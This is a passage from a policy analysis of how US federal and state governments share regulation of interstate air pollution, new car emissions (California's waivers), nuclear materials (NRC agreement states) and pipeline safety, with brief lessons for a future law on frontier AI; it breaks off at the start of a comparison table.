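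The EPA did worse in the next round. After rejecting 21 state plans for the 2015 ozone standard, it issued a federal plan for 23 states, again using a cost test. Many states challenged the rejections in their regional appeals courts, which paused them one by one until the federal plan no longer applied to 12 of the 23 states. Those 12 accounted for more than 70% of the emissions the EPA had meant to address.

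Ohio, two other states and several companies then asked the Supreme Court to pause what remained. The EPA had set its cost thresholds at the point where further spending would do little more to improve air quality downwind, based on all 23 states together. The challengers said the right thresholds might be different for a smaller group. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices agreed that the EPA had probably not explained why its thresholds still applied to fewer states, and they suspended the plan while the case continued. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the thresholds depended on equipment costs in each industry, not on the number of states taking part.

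In March 2025 the new administration announced that it would rework the federal plan. More than six years after the states' plans were due, downwind states had neither adequate plans from many upwind states nor a working federal substitute. The Act's design is weakest on pollution that crosses state lines, because the upwind state that has to act gets none of the benefit, no automatic sanction applies, and the federal plan has to survive lawsuits from dozens of states and companies.

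### New cars: a ban, a waiver and a copy

Congress treated cars differently because the same model goes on sale in every state. The first federal law on car emissions, passed in 1965, left state rules in place, and states then became more active. A court later described the prospect of differing state rules as "an anarchic patchwork" that threatened to create nightmares for manufacturers. Congress responded with the Air Quality Act of 1967, which barred states from setting their own standards for new vehicles but made an exception for California, as the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2024) explains.

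Under section 209, printed in the U.S. Code's *State standards* (2021), no state may "adopt or attempt to enforce" an emission standard for new vehicles, even one stricter than the federal standard. A state also may not require its own inspection or approval of a new car's emissions before the first sale, even if it doubts the federal tests.

California got its exception because it had started first, with a statewide programme in 1957, ten years before the ban. Senator George Murphy of California told Congress that his state would act as "a testing agent" for the country, and it did. The federal government borrowed most of its first car standards from California, and California required carmakers to install computers that detect faults in the emission controls two years before Congress did. California's regulators also helped expose Volkswagen's cheating on diesel tests in 2015.

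To use the exception, California adopts a standard, decides that its standards taken together protect health at least as well as the federal ones, and asks the EPA for a waiver of the ban. The EPA may refuse on only three grounds: that California's decision was arbitrary, that the state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards don't give manufacturers enough time or are otherwise inconsistent with the Act's rules for federal car standards. The EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and fully refused only one request.

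Since 1977, section 177 has let other states adopt California's standards in place of the federal ones. The standards must be identical to California's, and both California and the other state must adopt them at least two years before the model year they cover. In 1990 Congress also barred states from doing anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle", meaning one that differs from the car certified in California. New York could not, for example, keep California's limits but add a winter test, because carmakers might then need a different engine for New York.

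A maker therefore faces at most two emission standards for any type of vehicle, the federal one and California's, however many states want something stricter. California's air regulator estimated that the states following California's standards accounted for 39.7% of new cars and light trucks and 25.4% of new heavy vehicles, a large enough market for makers to design for. The arrangement works better for emission limits than for sales quotas. A maker can meet a tailpipe limit in every state with one car. But California has also required makers to sell a rising share of electric vehicles, and a maker must meet such a quota separately in each state that copies it, even where few buyers want electric vehicles.

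Greenhouse gases made California's special treatment harder to justify. That treatment rested on the state's smog, which is local, whereas carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted. In the proceedings over a 2013 waiver, a trade association of oil refiners argued that California's conditions were not extraordinary "compared to the rest of the nation" on climate. The EPA had already rejected that argument in 2009, citing the state's wildfires, coast and water supply, and evidence that heat makes its ozone worse. It also put the burden of proof on the waiver's opponents. The refiners' argument is serious, since many states could point to harm from climate change. But the test under the Act is whether California needs its own standards, and the EPA has generally applied that test to the state's vehicle programme as a whole.

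Whether California could set its own greenhouse gas and electric car rules came to depend on who was president. In 2019, the EPA under President Trump withdrew the parts of the state's 2013 waiver that covered them, and in 2022, under President Biden, it restored them. Meanwhile, Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen had signed agreements with California to keep cutting emissions. They had already paid to redesign their cars, and a federal rule that kept changing was of little use to them.

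### How Congress cancelled three waivers

In 2025 the second Trump administration used the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a method that the next president can't easily reverse. The Act lets Congress cancel a new agency rule by a simple majority in each house, with no filibuster in the Senate. The agency may not then issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new law allows it.

The EPA had always treated California's waivers as decisions about a single applicant, which the Congressional Review Act of 1996 doesn't cover, and had said so in the waivers themselves. In February 2025 it sent three of them to Congress as rules anyway. One covered regulations that would have ended sales of new gasoline-powered cars after 2035. Another covered a requirement that zero-emission models make up 40% to 75% of new truck sales by 2035, depending on the type of truck. The third covered limits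 on nitrogen oxides from heavy engines.

The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on such questions, concluded in March 2025 that the waivers were not rules, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed. The House voted to cancel the waivers anyway, and the Senate's Republican leaders persuaded the chamber to reinterpret its procedures so that it could vote too. President Trump signed the three resolutions on June 12. Other states may copy only standards for which California holds a waiver, so the resolutions also removed the legal basis for those states' copies.

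California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that the EPA exceeded its authority when it reclassified the waivers, and that the reclassification was a pretext for using the fast procedure (Climate Litigation Database). The government replied, "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law" (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers*, 2025). The government has the easier case. The 1996 act bars courts from reviewing actions taken under it, and whatever the EPA did wrong beforehand, both houses passed the resolutions and the president signed them. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said that some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge" from an earlier appeals court ruling (Atkins, *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*, 2026). The case was still pending in early November.

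On June 12, 2026, the EPA tried again, sending Congress four more waivers, one of them from 2009, that covered cars, light trucks and lawn and garden equipment. In July it added two covering ocean-going ships and harbour craft. This time California went to court before Congress had voted. On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the EPA to restore the position as it stood before June. The agency had argued that it had merely sent Congress a report. Howell wrote that it was asking the court to "engage in Orwellian doublethink", reasoning that the EPA had either changed the legal status of the waivers, which a court can review, or told Congress something untrue.

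The administration appealed on September 15. Reuters reported that by then Howell had also ruled against the referral of the ship and harbour craft waivers (Shepardson, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*, 2026). On November 4 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and other Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn the September 2 ruling, arguing that it intruded on Congress's control of its own procedures. The Senate had not voted on the four waivers and had effectively run out of time to use the fast procedure on them (Shepardson, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*, 2026). The federal government is also suing California over its older clean-car rules, and truck makers have gone to court to argue that federal law bars the state's truck standards now that the waivers are gone.

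California's exception proved fragile because it rested on a series of federal permissions rather than a standing right. Each new administration could attack those permissions, while the ban on states setting their own car standards was permanent. The EPA and Congress have also loosened the federal rules on cars. A state that wants cleaner new cars than federal law requires now has fewer California standards to copy, and it may not write its own.

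## Nuclear materials: agreement states

A hospital or factory that uses radioactive materials usually answers to one radiation regulator, either its state or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and nuclear materials. A state that has taken over this regulation by formal agreement is called an "agreement state". Congress divided oversight differently in the Clean Air Act, which lets both the EPA and a state take the same polluter to court.

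Most of the material is used outside power plants. Hospitals use it to find and treat tumours, road builders use it in gauges that measure how tightly soil is packed, and inspection crews use strong sources to photograph the welds in pipes. The sources range from nearly harmless to dangerous enough to kill a person who handles them without shielding.

### How a state takes over

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave control of nuclear materials to a federal commission, the NRC's predecessor, and left the states' role unclear. In 1959 Congress added section 274, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, which allows the commission to hand some of its work to a state by agreement. An agreement can cover three kinds of material. Byproduct material is mostly material that became radioactive in a reactor, such as the cobalt in some cancer machines. Source material is uranium and thorium. Special nuclear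 material is plutonium and enriched uranium, which a state can regulate only in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction.

The NRC may not transfer to the states its authority over reactors, enrichment plants, imports and exports, or disposal at sea. It also keeps its powers over national security and the theft of special nuclear material, and it still regulates federal agencies and tribal lands inside agreement states, as the NRC explains. This division is roughly based on the risk of a reactor accident or a bomb rather than the danger to an individual. An agreement state therefore regulates a hospital's cancer treatment machine even if its radioactive source could kill someone.

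To get an agreement, the governor must certify that the state has a programme that protects people from radiation. The NRC must then find the programme "adequate", meaning that it protects health and safety within the state, and "compatible", meaning that it fits with regulation in the rest of the country. If the state passes both tests, the NRC has to sign, even if it thinks it would do a better job itself.

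An agreement also takes away the NRC's ordinary power over the companies and hospitals it covers. To regulate a careless hospital in an agreement state itself, the NRC would first have to suspend or end all or part of the agreement, normally after offering the state a hearing. It can skip the hearing in an emergency, but only if the state has failed to act within a reasonable time, and only as far as needed to end the danger.

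Indiana became the 41st agreement state on September 30, 2026 (gHale, 2026, *Indiana Gains Oversight of Radioactive Materials*). According to the NRC's timeline, it began drafting its application in July 2021 and sent the first draft in February 2024, so joining took more than five years.

The NRC's *State of Indiana* (2026) describes how the agency's staff assessed the state against 28 criteria. Indiana had adopted sixteen parts of the federal rules by reference, and its staff had gone along on NRC inspections. It planned to oversee 213 licences with the equivalent of four full-time professionals. The reviewers found a few mismatches between Indiana's rules and the federal ones, and accepted the state's promise to fix them when it next revised its regulations.

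A state can also take on only part of the work. In March 2026 Wyoming oversaw 14 licences and the NRC oversaw another 70 there, according to the NRC's *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses* (2026). In April the NRC (2026) widened Wyoming's agreement to cover source material that companies recover while processing other minerals.

### Which rules must match

The NRC chooses between a federal floor and a federal ceiling one rule at a time, whereas Congress often has to make that choice for a whole subject. The NRC's *Adequacy and Compatibility of Program Elements for Agreement State Programs* (2018) sorts the agency's rules and procedures into six categories.

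| Category | What it covers | What a state must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Basic radiation standards and terms | Match the NRC | Dose limit for the public |
| B | Activities that cross state lines | Match the NRC | Packaging for transport |
| C | Other rules that prevent gaps or conflicts between states | Achieve the same aim, more strictly if it likes | Cleaning up a site before a licence ends |
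| D | Everything else within a state's reach | Nothing | Enforcement policy |
| Health and safety | Rules whose absence could lead to a dangerous exposure | Achieve the same aim, more strictly if it likes | Automatic locks on irradiators |
| NRC | Subjects reserved to the federal government | Stay out | Exports |

The federal dose limit for the public is 100 millirem a year from a licensee's operations, about a third of what an average American gets from natural sources. An agreement state may neither raise nor lower that limit.

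States can set stricter clean-up limits than the NRC. When a company gives up its licence, the NRC lets anyone use the site if the remaining contamination would expose a person to no more than 25 millirem a year. Massachusetts sets its limit at 10. Because a site can't move, the stricter limit doesn't affect a company that works only in Ohio, whereas a special Massachusetts rule on transport packaging would affect every truck carrying radioactive material through the state.

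State rules never match the NRC's exactly. States may use their own wording as long as the meaning is the same. They normally have three years to adopt a new federal rule, so neighbouring states can apply different versions during that time. The NRC (2026) has a policy of involving states early in writing its rules, and state officials sit on many of its working groups. Some states have still found category B too rigid. Dillon reported in the trade press that state officials wanted more flexibility and wanted the NRC to judge compatibility by how well a programme performs.

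A bigger strain is coming from the federal government. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale and to reconsider the assumptions behind its radiation limits. The agreement states will have to update their own rules to stay compatible. If the NRC loosens a category A or B rule, every agreement state must loosen its own, even if its voters object. If the NRC loosens a category C rule, a state may keep its stricter version. The NRC decides which category each rule belongs to, and the categories matter much more when the federal government is loosening rules than when it is tightening them.

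### One licence, many states

Suppose a company in Ohio, an agreement state, sends a crew with a strong radioactive source to check welds in Idaho, where the NRC is the regulator. The NRC's reciprocity rule lets the company work in NRC territory on its Ohio licence for up to 180 days in a calendar year if it files a notice at least three days ahead and pays a fee. Agreement states have similar rules for visiting companies, and Indiana and the NRC committed in their agreement to recognise each other's licences.

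Under reciprocity, a visiting crew does not need a second approval, but it must still follow the host's rules, and the host can inspect it. This avoids the delays that fifty separate approvals would cause. Idaho can accept a licence from Ohio because both places use nearly the same standards and the NRC reviews Ohio's programme. Similarly, for equipment, the NRC or a state evaluates the design of a source or device once and enters it in a national registry that the others rely on.

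The weakness is that everyone's safety depends on the most careless licensing office. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had set up a fake company and obtained a materials licence from the NRC in 28 days without any visit from an inspector. They then altered the licence and arranged to buy more material than it allowed. They also applied to an agreement state but withdrew when its officials said they would visit the site first. One test can't show that states are generally more careful, but it does undercut the assumption that the federal office is always safer.

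### Reviews, ratings and probation

The NRC normally reviews each agreement state every four years, or every five if all its ratings were satisfactory in the last two reviews. The NRC's *Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program (IMPEP)* (2019) sets out the method. Five indicators apply to every programme:

- the number and training of its staff
- whether inspections happen on time
- the quality of those inspections
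- the quality of licensing decisions
- how it handles incidents and allegations, including whether it passes reports to the NRC on time

Other parts of the review cover the state's laws and regulations and, if the state handles them, device evaluation, waste disposal and uranium recovery. The reviewers read a sample of files and go out with state inspectors to watch them work.

The review teams include staff from the NRC and other agreement states. A state representative also joins the board that discusses the results, but a senior NRC manager makes the final decision. The NRC reviews its own materials programmes against the same five indicators. The reviews focus much more on whether an office is doing its job than on whether fewer people get hurt, so a good rating is only indirect evidence of safety.

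Each indicator gets one of three ratings: satisfactory, satisfactory but needs improvement, or unsatisfactory. Two middle ratings can lead to monitoring, which mostly means more frequent contact. One unsatisfactory rating, or three middle ones, can lead to heightened oversight, under which the state must write an improvement plan and report on its progress. The next steps are probation, suspension of the agreement and termination, all of which the NRC's commissioners must approve.

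The early steps are fairly quick, but the later ones can be very slow. The NRC can put a state on probation if it has not improved enough after two or more review cycles under heightened oversight. Two cycles normally take eight years, though the NRC can schedule reviews sooner and has other grounds for acting. In 2013 it put Georgia on probation, a step it has rarely taken, because of persistent weaknesses in the state's programme. The NRC lifted the probation after Georgia improved, and the state was overseeing 365 licences in March 2026.

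### Idaho gives its programme back

Idaho signed an agreement in 1968, but by the start of the 1990s it was struggling to fund and staff its programme properly. In 1991 the governor asked the NRC to take the work back, and the NRC has regulated the state's users ever since. Section 274 lets a governor ask for this at any time, and the NRC has never ended a whole agreement against a state's will.

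The return worked because the NRC already had rules, licence reviewers and inspectors doing the same job in other states. Idaho's users moved to a new regulator without a gap in oversight.

Idaho is also small, with only 65 licences in March 2026, and a programme needs a minimum number of trained people however few users it has. Suppose, hypothetically, that four specialists and their equipment cost $600,000 a year and that licence fees cover all of it. The average user would pay about $2,800 in Indiana, which has 213 licences, and about $9,200 in Idaho. Size is not the only reason states stay out, since Michigan has 338 licences and has never joined.

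Users pay for much of the system through licence fees. The ExchangeMonitor's *Indiana sets out to become an NRC agreement state* (2026) notes that an agreement state receives some of this revenue to support its programme. The NRC does not pay the states' running costs, but it may train their staff, with or without charge, and it covers some smaller expenses. In 2026 these included travel and registration for a representative of each state to attend the states' annual meeting, according to the NRC's *Agreement State Communications for 2026* (2026).

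At an NRC meeting in 2026, Sarah Sanderlin, who chairs the Organization of Agreement States, told the commissioners that a lack of staff and training had left gaps in many state programmes. States have been lending one another staff and expertise to fill them. These shortages are a warning for any plan that gives fifty states a technical job, because they exist even though radiation safety has had more than sixty years to build up a supply of specialists.

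Even so, the states oversaw 14,916 of the country's 16,740 specific licences, or 89%, in March 2026, and Indiana has since joined, raising the share to about 90%. Taking over Idaho's programme was easy, but the NRC's threat to take over a large state's programme becomes less believable as more states join. The NRC directly oversees only about 1,600 licences, so its workload would rise by roughly 80% if Texas, with 1,323, gave its programme back.

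The arrangement has probably avoided a race to the bottom, partly because the most important standards must match and partly because states have little reason to compete for the industry. A hospital is unlikely to move to another state for laxer rules on its cancer treatment machines.

### Where the courts drew the line

Section 274 lets a state with an agreement regulate radiation, and it also preserves state power over nuclear activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". Courts have had to decide what power remains for a state that wants to control a reactor or that has no agreement.

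Minnesota issued a waste permit for a new reactor at Monticello that set limits on radioactive releases far below the federal ones. In *Northern States Power Co. v. Minnesota* (1971), a federal appeals court struck down the state limits. It reasoned that Congress had listed what the commission could hand over to the states and had left reactors off the list. The state limits were invalid even if the plant could have obeyed both sets, because the federal government occupied the field. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision without an opinion in 1972.

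California instead passed a law in 1976 that barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a way to permanently dispose of their high-level waste. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, apart from the limited powers it had ceded to the states, but upheld the law. California said its concern was economic, because a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down and leave customers with the bill. The Court accepted this explanation without looking for a hidden safety motive. A state could therefore block new reactors on economic grounds even though it couldn't regulate their safety.

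Karen Silkwood worked at Kerr-McGee's plutonium plant in Oklahoma. In November 1974, shortly before she died in a car crash, tests found plutonium on her body and in her apartment. Her father sued, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Kerr-McGee argued that the award amounted to a state safety rule. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court disagreed by 5–4. Congress had set up an insurance scheme for nuclear accidents on the assumption that injured people could sue under state law, and the majority concluded that Congress was willing to tolerate the tension between federal safety regulation and state damages awards. The dissenters had a point, since a large enough verdict pushes a company to do more than the federal rules require. But a ruling for Kerr-McGee would have left injured people with little remedy, because Congress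 had not created a federal one.

In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), a company that wanted to mine the country's largest known uranium deposit challenged Virginia's ban on uranium mining. It argued that the state's real fear was radiation from the milling and waste that would follow, both of which the NRC regulates. The Court upheld the ban 6–3. The Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC authority over uranium only after it is removed from the ground, and leaves mining on private land to the states. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three of the six justices in the majority, warned against judging a state law by the motives of the legislators who passed it. Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, thought this let a state control a federal subject by regulating a related activity.

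The gap Roberts described would probably reappear in any AI law that reserved safety to the federal government and left everything else to the states. A state could not set its own tests for dangerous capabilities, but it could refuse permission for a data centre because of the centre's electricity or water use. Unless Congress addressed such state laws directly, the courts would have to decide whether to accept the state's stated reason or examine its motive.

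## Pipelines: state certification and federal control of interstate lines

Ohio's inspectors usually oversee gas pipelines that start and end in Ohio, while federal inspectors oversee those that bring gas in from Louisiana, even if the two kinds of line run through the same field. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, writes the minimum safety standards for both. States may set stricter standards for local lines but not for lines that cross state borders, and no state has an exception like California's for car emissions.

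The Congressional Research Service's *DOT's Federal Pipeline Safety Program* (2025) puts the U.S. pipeline network at 3.3 million miles. About half a million miles are large transmission lines, which move gas, oil and fuel over long distances. Another 2.4 million miles are mains and service lines that distribute gas to 72 million customers. Most of the rest are gathering lines from wells.

### What a state certifies

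Under section 60105 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a state agency takes charge of intrastate pipelines by sending the federal government a certificate every year. The agency, usually the utility commission that also sets gas prices, declares that it has adopted every applicable federal standard more than 120 days old, that qualified state employees carry out inspections, that it can seek fines and court orders much like the federal ones, and that it has enough inspectors. It attaches a count of its inspections and a list of the year's serious accidents.

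While a state's certificate is valid, PHMSA may not enforce its own standards on the lines the state regulates. The state makes the certification itself and PHMSA checks it afterwards, whereas the NRC must find a state's nuclear programme adequate before handing over any work.

If PHMSA decides that a state is not enforcing the standards satisfactorily, it can reject the state's certificate and take over enforcement. It must first offer a hearing, where the state has to prove that its enforcement is satisfactory. A new pipeline standard applies directly to local lines until the state adopts it and certifies that it has, which avoids the three-year delay that nuclear rules allow.

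Only a state with a current certificate may add stricter rules, and they must be compatible with the federal minimum. A state that wants stricter rules must therefore also enforce the federal minimum.

### Lines that cross a border

For interstate lines, section 60104 bars states from adopting or keeping any safety standards, even ones identical to the federal rules. Congress included this ban in the original 1968 act, which a federal appeals court quoted in *Natural Gas Pipeline Co. of America v. Railroad Commission of Texas*. Without the ban, a line through six states might need six different valve spacings, and gas customers at the far end would pay for meeting each state's requirements.

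Congress later added one exception, which lets states enforce their "one-call" laws. These laws require anyone who plans to dig to call a central number first so that pipeline owners can mark their lines. The statute also gives PHMSA no power over a pipeline's route. A state with authority over land use can therefore still object to where an interstate oil line goes, though not to how the company welds it. The state could use such an objection to disguise a safety rule, the same risk that worried Chief Justice Roberts in the uranium case.

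States can also inspect without enforcing. A state that can't meet the conditions for a certificate may sign an agreement under section 60106 to inspect its local lines and report probable violations to PHMSA, which decides whether to punish them. According to slides in PHMSA's *State Programs*, ten states inspected 93 underground gas storage sites and enforced the rules there under certificates in 2022. Alabama, California, Illinois and Indiana inspected another 52 under agreements, and PHMSA oversaw 255 itself.

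PHMSA can also make a state its agent for interstate lines. State inspectors then check those lines against federal standards, and PHMSA pays part of their costs, but Congress has forbidden PHMSA to delegate enforcement.

| Arrangement | Lines covered | Who inspects | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Inside the state | State | State |
| Agreement | Inside the state | State | PHMSA |
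| Interstate agent | Crossing state lines | State, for PHMSA | PHMSA |
| None | Both | PHMSA | PHMSA |

A state working under an agreement can report a probable violation to PHMSA but can't act on it. Since 2002, Congress has required PHMSA to respond to such a report within 60 days, either by taking enforcement action or by explaining in writing why it won't. This adds very little work for PHMSA and keeps reports from going unanswered.

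PHMSA must find in writing, before it signs a new agreement on interstate lines, that the extra work would not weaken the state's oversight of its own lines. It must end the agreement if that oversight does weaken. Few states have served as agents. PHMSA's *2019 Appendix F State Pipeline Program Certification Agreement Status* (2018) lists five for hazardous liquids (mostly oil and fuel) in late 2018. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported the same year that PHMSA had signalled that it was moving away from using agents as bigger budgets let it hire more federal inspectors. GAO objected that PHMSA had not worked out how many federal and state inspectors it would need.

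Since 2016, a certified state has also had the right to join a federal inspection of an interstate line on request. In 2018, *State Participation in Interstate Pipeline Inspections*, the law firm Bracewell's summary of the GAO report, noted that no state had yet done so.

### Who does the work, and who pays

Every state except Alaska and Hawaii takes part, and the states cover over 85% of the infrastructure that PHMSA regulates, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Report 119-102* (2026). NARUC, the state utility regulators' association, told Congress in *Pipeline Safety/PHMSA Reauthorization Legislation* (2026) that the states oversee more than 99% of gas distribution mileage but only 35% of gas transmission mileage. Only 15 states run programmes for hazardous liquids, so PHMSA inspects local oil lines in the other states too.

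The Senate committee counted about 450 state inspectors and 232 federal inspection and enforcement staff. On NARUC's mileage figures, each state inspector is responsible for more than 5,500 miles of gas pipe. That is too much to inspect directly, so inspectors mostly check companies' records and procedures and visit a sample of sites. Oversight therefore depends heavily on whether those records are accurate.

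Section 60107 lets PHMSA pay up to 80% of a state programme's costs, mainly from fees on pipeline companies. In practice the most a state can get is about 78.5%, because the grant also depends on a performance score. NARUC reports that states got back much less, at 63% of their spending in 2022, 53% in 2023, 68% in 2024 and 64% in 2025. PHMSA's *State Pipeline Safety Program Base and Underground Natural Gas Storage Grant Awards* (2025) lists $82 million in grants for gas and liquid programmes that the states expected to cost $145.6 million. That is 56%, lower than NARUC's figure for the same year because NARUC counted what states actually spent.

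The states complain that Congress gives them more duties while paying a smaller share of the cost than it promised. They have a good case, but they have stayed in the programme. A state that left would save its share of the cost, but it would lose control of its local gas lines, and its governor would still get the blame for an explosion.

PHMSA scores each state every year, partly on the documents the state files and partly on a visit in which federal staff read inspection files and watch a state inspector at work. The scores differ little between states. In 2025, 24 of the 49 gas programmes on PHMSA's list received the top rate of 58.39% of their estimated costs, and all but two received at least 92% of that rate. California fell slightly short of the top rate, which cost it about $290,000 on a $12.4 million programme. Either nearly every state does the job well or the scoring is too generous.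 The worst pipeline accident in recent California history gives some reason to suspect the scoring.

### San Bruno

On September 9, 2010, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas transmission line burst under a residential neighbourhood in San Bruno, near San Francisco. According to the Congressional Research Service, the explosion and fire killed eight people, injured 60 and destroyed 37 homes. The line ran entirely inside California, so the California Public Utilities Commission regulated its safety, under a programme it certified to PHMSA each year.

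The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2011. PG&E had laid that stretch of line in 1956 with several short lengths of pipe whose seams the manufacturer had welded only part of the way through. The flaw was visible from inside the pipe, and PG&E's records wrongly described the pipe as seamless. One of the bad welds cracked further over the next 54 years and gave way when poorly planned electrical work at a control terminal let the pressure rise. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas because it had no automatic or remotely controlled valves that could isolate the break.

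Federal rules already required PG&E to look for such weaknesses. But the company chose its inspection methods based on its records, and since the records showed no seam, it used a method that detects corrosion but not bad welds.

A test that filled the pipe with water at high pressure would probably have exposed the defect. California had required such tests since 1961 and the federal government since 1970, but both exempted lines that were already in the ground. The board named these exemptions as a contributing cause. Under section 60104, a new design, construction or initial testing standard still does not apply to existing pipelines.

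The board also blamed the regulators. California's commission had audited PG&E's inspection programme and missed its faults, and the board listed this among the causes of the accident. It also found that PHMSA had monitored state programmes weakly, so neither level of government was overseeing the company effectively. The commission relied on PG&E, which relied on its own records. Federal oversight did little good when PHMSA reviewed the commission's paperwork without inspecting the pipe itself.

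### What changed after San Bruno

In June 2011, before the federal government acted, California's commission ordered gas companies to test or replace every transmission line that had no record of a pressure test. A state's certificate allows it to set stricter rules like this one. In 2015 the commission penalised PG&E $1.6 billion and required it to spend more than half of that on pipeline safety. In 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of five violations of pipeline safety law and of obstructing the board's investigation.

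In a law signed in January 2012, Congress told PHMSA to deal with untested lines across the country. PHMSA issued the rule in 2019 and gave companies until 2035, 25 years after the explosion, to finish the work. Its 2022 rule on fast-closing valves covers new and replaced lines, but the safety board had also wanted the valves on existing lines in populated areas. Those lines will eventually get them as companies replace old pipe, but much of that pipe will stay in the ground for decades.

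Supervision of state programmes improved more slowly. In 2014 the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that PHMSA still wasn't managing and overseeing them effectively. That year PG&E also disclosed emails in which its executives had privately lobbied members of the California commission over which judge would hear one of its rate cases, something no annual certificate would have revealed.

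The results in California are mixed. The state has not had another transmission line explosion on the scale of San Bruno. But commission staff reported in 2018 that PG&E had falsified records for years after the explosion, this time about whether it had marked its underground lines in time for people who planned to dig. And in 2015 a gas storage field at Aliso Canyon, in Los Angeles County, leaked 5.4 billion cubic feet of gas and forced thousands of households to move out temporarily. There were no federal safety standards for underground gas storage at the time, so only state rules applied. In 2016 Congress ordered PHMSA to write federal standards.

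### Merrimack Valley

On September 13, 2018, explosions and fires broke out across Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts. They killed one person, injured 21, damaged 131 buildings and forced 30,000 people to leave their homes.

A contractor for Columbia Gas of Massachusetts was replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one. Sensors on the old main controlled the valves that fed gas into the neighbourhood, and the company's plans did not include moving the sensors. When workers disconnected the old main, its pressure fell, so the valves opened wider. This sent gas at far too high a pressure into the new main and from there into people's boilers and stoves.

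In its 2019 report, the safety board blamed the company's weak engineering management and the system's inadequate protection against excess pressure. Massachusetts had exempted gas utilities from a general requirement that a licensed professional engineer approve engineering plans, but it ended the exemption before the end of 2018.

The state's Department of Public Utilities had been short of pipeline inspectors, and federal reviewers had raised the shortage with it before the explosions. The board did not mention the shortage in its statement of probable cause. The fatal mistake was an omission in an engineering plan, and an inspector visiting the trench would have seen workers following that plan correctly. More inspectors would have helped only if some of them had the time and skill to review the plans.

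Congress still used the Leonel Rondon Pipeline Safety Act of 2020, named after the 18-year-old who died, to require states to certify that they have enough inspectors. The number depends on a federal formula that must now account for the mileage of pipe, how much of it is cast iron or bare steel, the age of the system and local geology. Congress also told PHMSA to write the requirement into its regulations by the end of 2022, but the agency didn't propose the change until September 2023.

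Massachusetts budgeted $5.9 million for its gas programme in 2025, according to PHMSA's list, compared with $5.1 million in Illinois and $2.8 million in Ohio, which both have far more pipe. Massachusetts therefore seems to have taken the lesson seriously, although spending more on inspectors does not guarantee safety.

The states failed in these two disasters because they had too few people with the right skills, and because the California commission had become too close to the company it regulated. Neither disaster looks like the result of a race to the bottom, because a city's gas mains can't move to another state. Federal minimum standards don't correct either of the states' problems, and the federal reviews that might have corrected them were too lenient.

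It is unclear from national accident figures whether the reforms worked. PHMSA credits its oversight with a 34% fall in serious incidents over twenty years. But the Congressional Research Service found no clear trend between 2014 and 2024 in incidents that killed or hospitalised people, which averaged 26 a year and caused about 11 deaths a year. Incidents that caused only damage or spills declined. Deaths are so few that a single explosion can greatly change the annual total. In 2023 an explosion at a chocolate factory in West Reading, Pennsylvania, killed seven people, and the safety board traced it partly to a fitting made of Aldyl-A, an old plastic with known problems.

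### A law that expired in 2023

Congress renews the pipeline safety programme every few years and has used those renewals to respond to accidents. The latest renewal expired in September 2023. Congress has kept funding the programme since then but has not updated it.

The Senate unanimously passed a five-year renewal in April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Pipeline Safety Programs Reauthorization Passed by Senate*, 2026). In July the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its own version by 41 votes to 8. Picon (2026) described that vote as clearing the way for talks between the two chambers in *Committee approves bipartisan pipeline safety bill*. Another House committee had approved a third bill the year before. As of early December 2026, Congress had apparently not enacted any of them.

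The Senate Commerce Committee's *Section-by-Section Analysis of the Pipeline Safety Act of 2025* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would let PHMSA allow certified states to concentrate inspections on the riskiest lines and rules. PHMSA could withdraw that permission, and the Transportation Department's inspector general would review each state's new approach after three years. California's programme had no such check on results from outside both the state and PHMSA before San Bruno. PHMSA would also have to publish a yearly summary of federal and state inspections and the enforcement that followed. The maximum fine for a series of related violations would rise from about $2.7 million to $4 million, which is still a small sum for a company of PG&E's size.

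PHMSA is often the slowest part of the system. The Senate committee complained that the agency had not finished work that Congress assigned it in 2011, 2016 and 2020. Under the bill, PHMSA's two top officials could not spend federal money on non-emergency travel if the agency failed to keep a public list of its overdue rules up to date.

The states' main objection to the Senate bill is that, unlike the House bills, it has no clause to protect their pipeline inspection grants. Congress wants states to adopt better practices for preventing damage by diggers, a major cause of accidents. NARUC fears that a state pipeline office could lose its inspection money if the state fell short. In many states that office has no power over the digging laws, which also involve telephone, water and electricity companies. The states are right to want the clause, because without it a state could end up with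 fewer pipeline inspectors because its legislature failed to act.

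## The three models compared, and how far they fit frontier AI

The table puts factories and cars in separate columns because the Clean Air Act treats them so differently.

| | Factories (Clean Air Act) | New cars (Clean Air Act) | Nuclear materials | Pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
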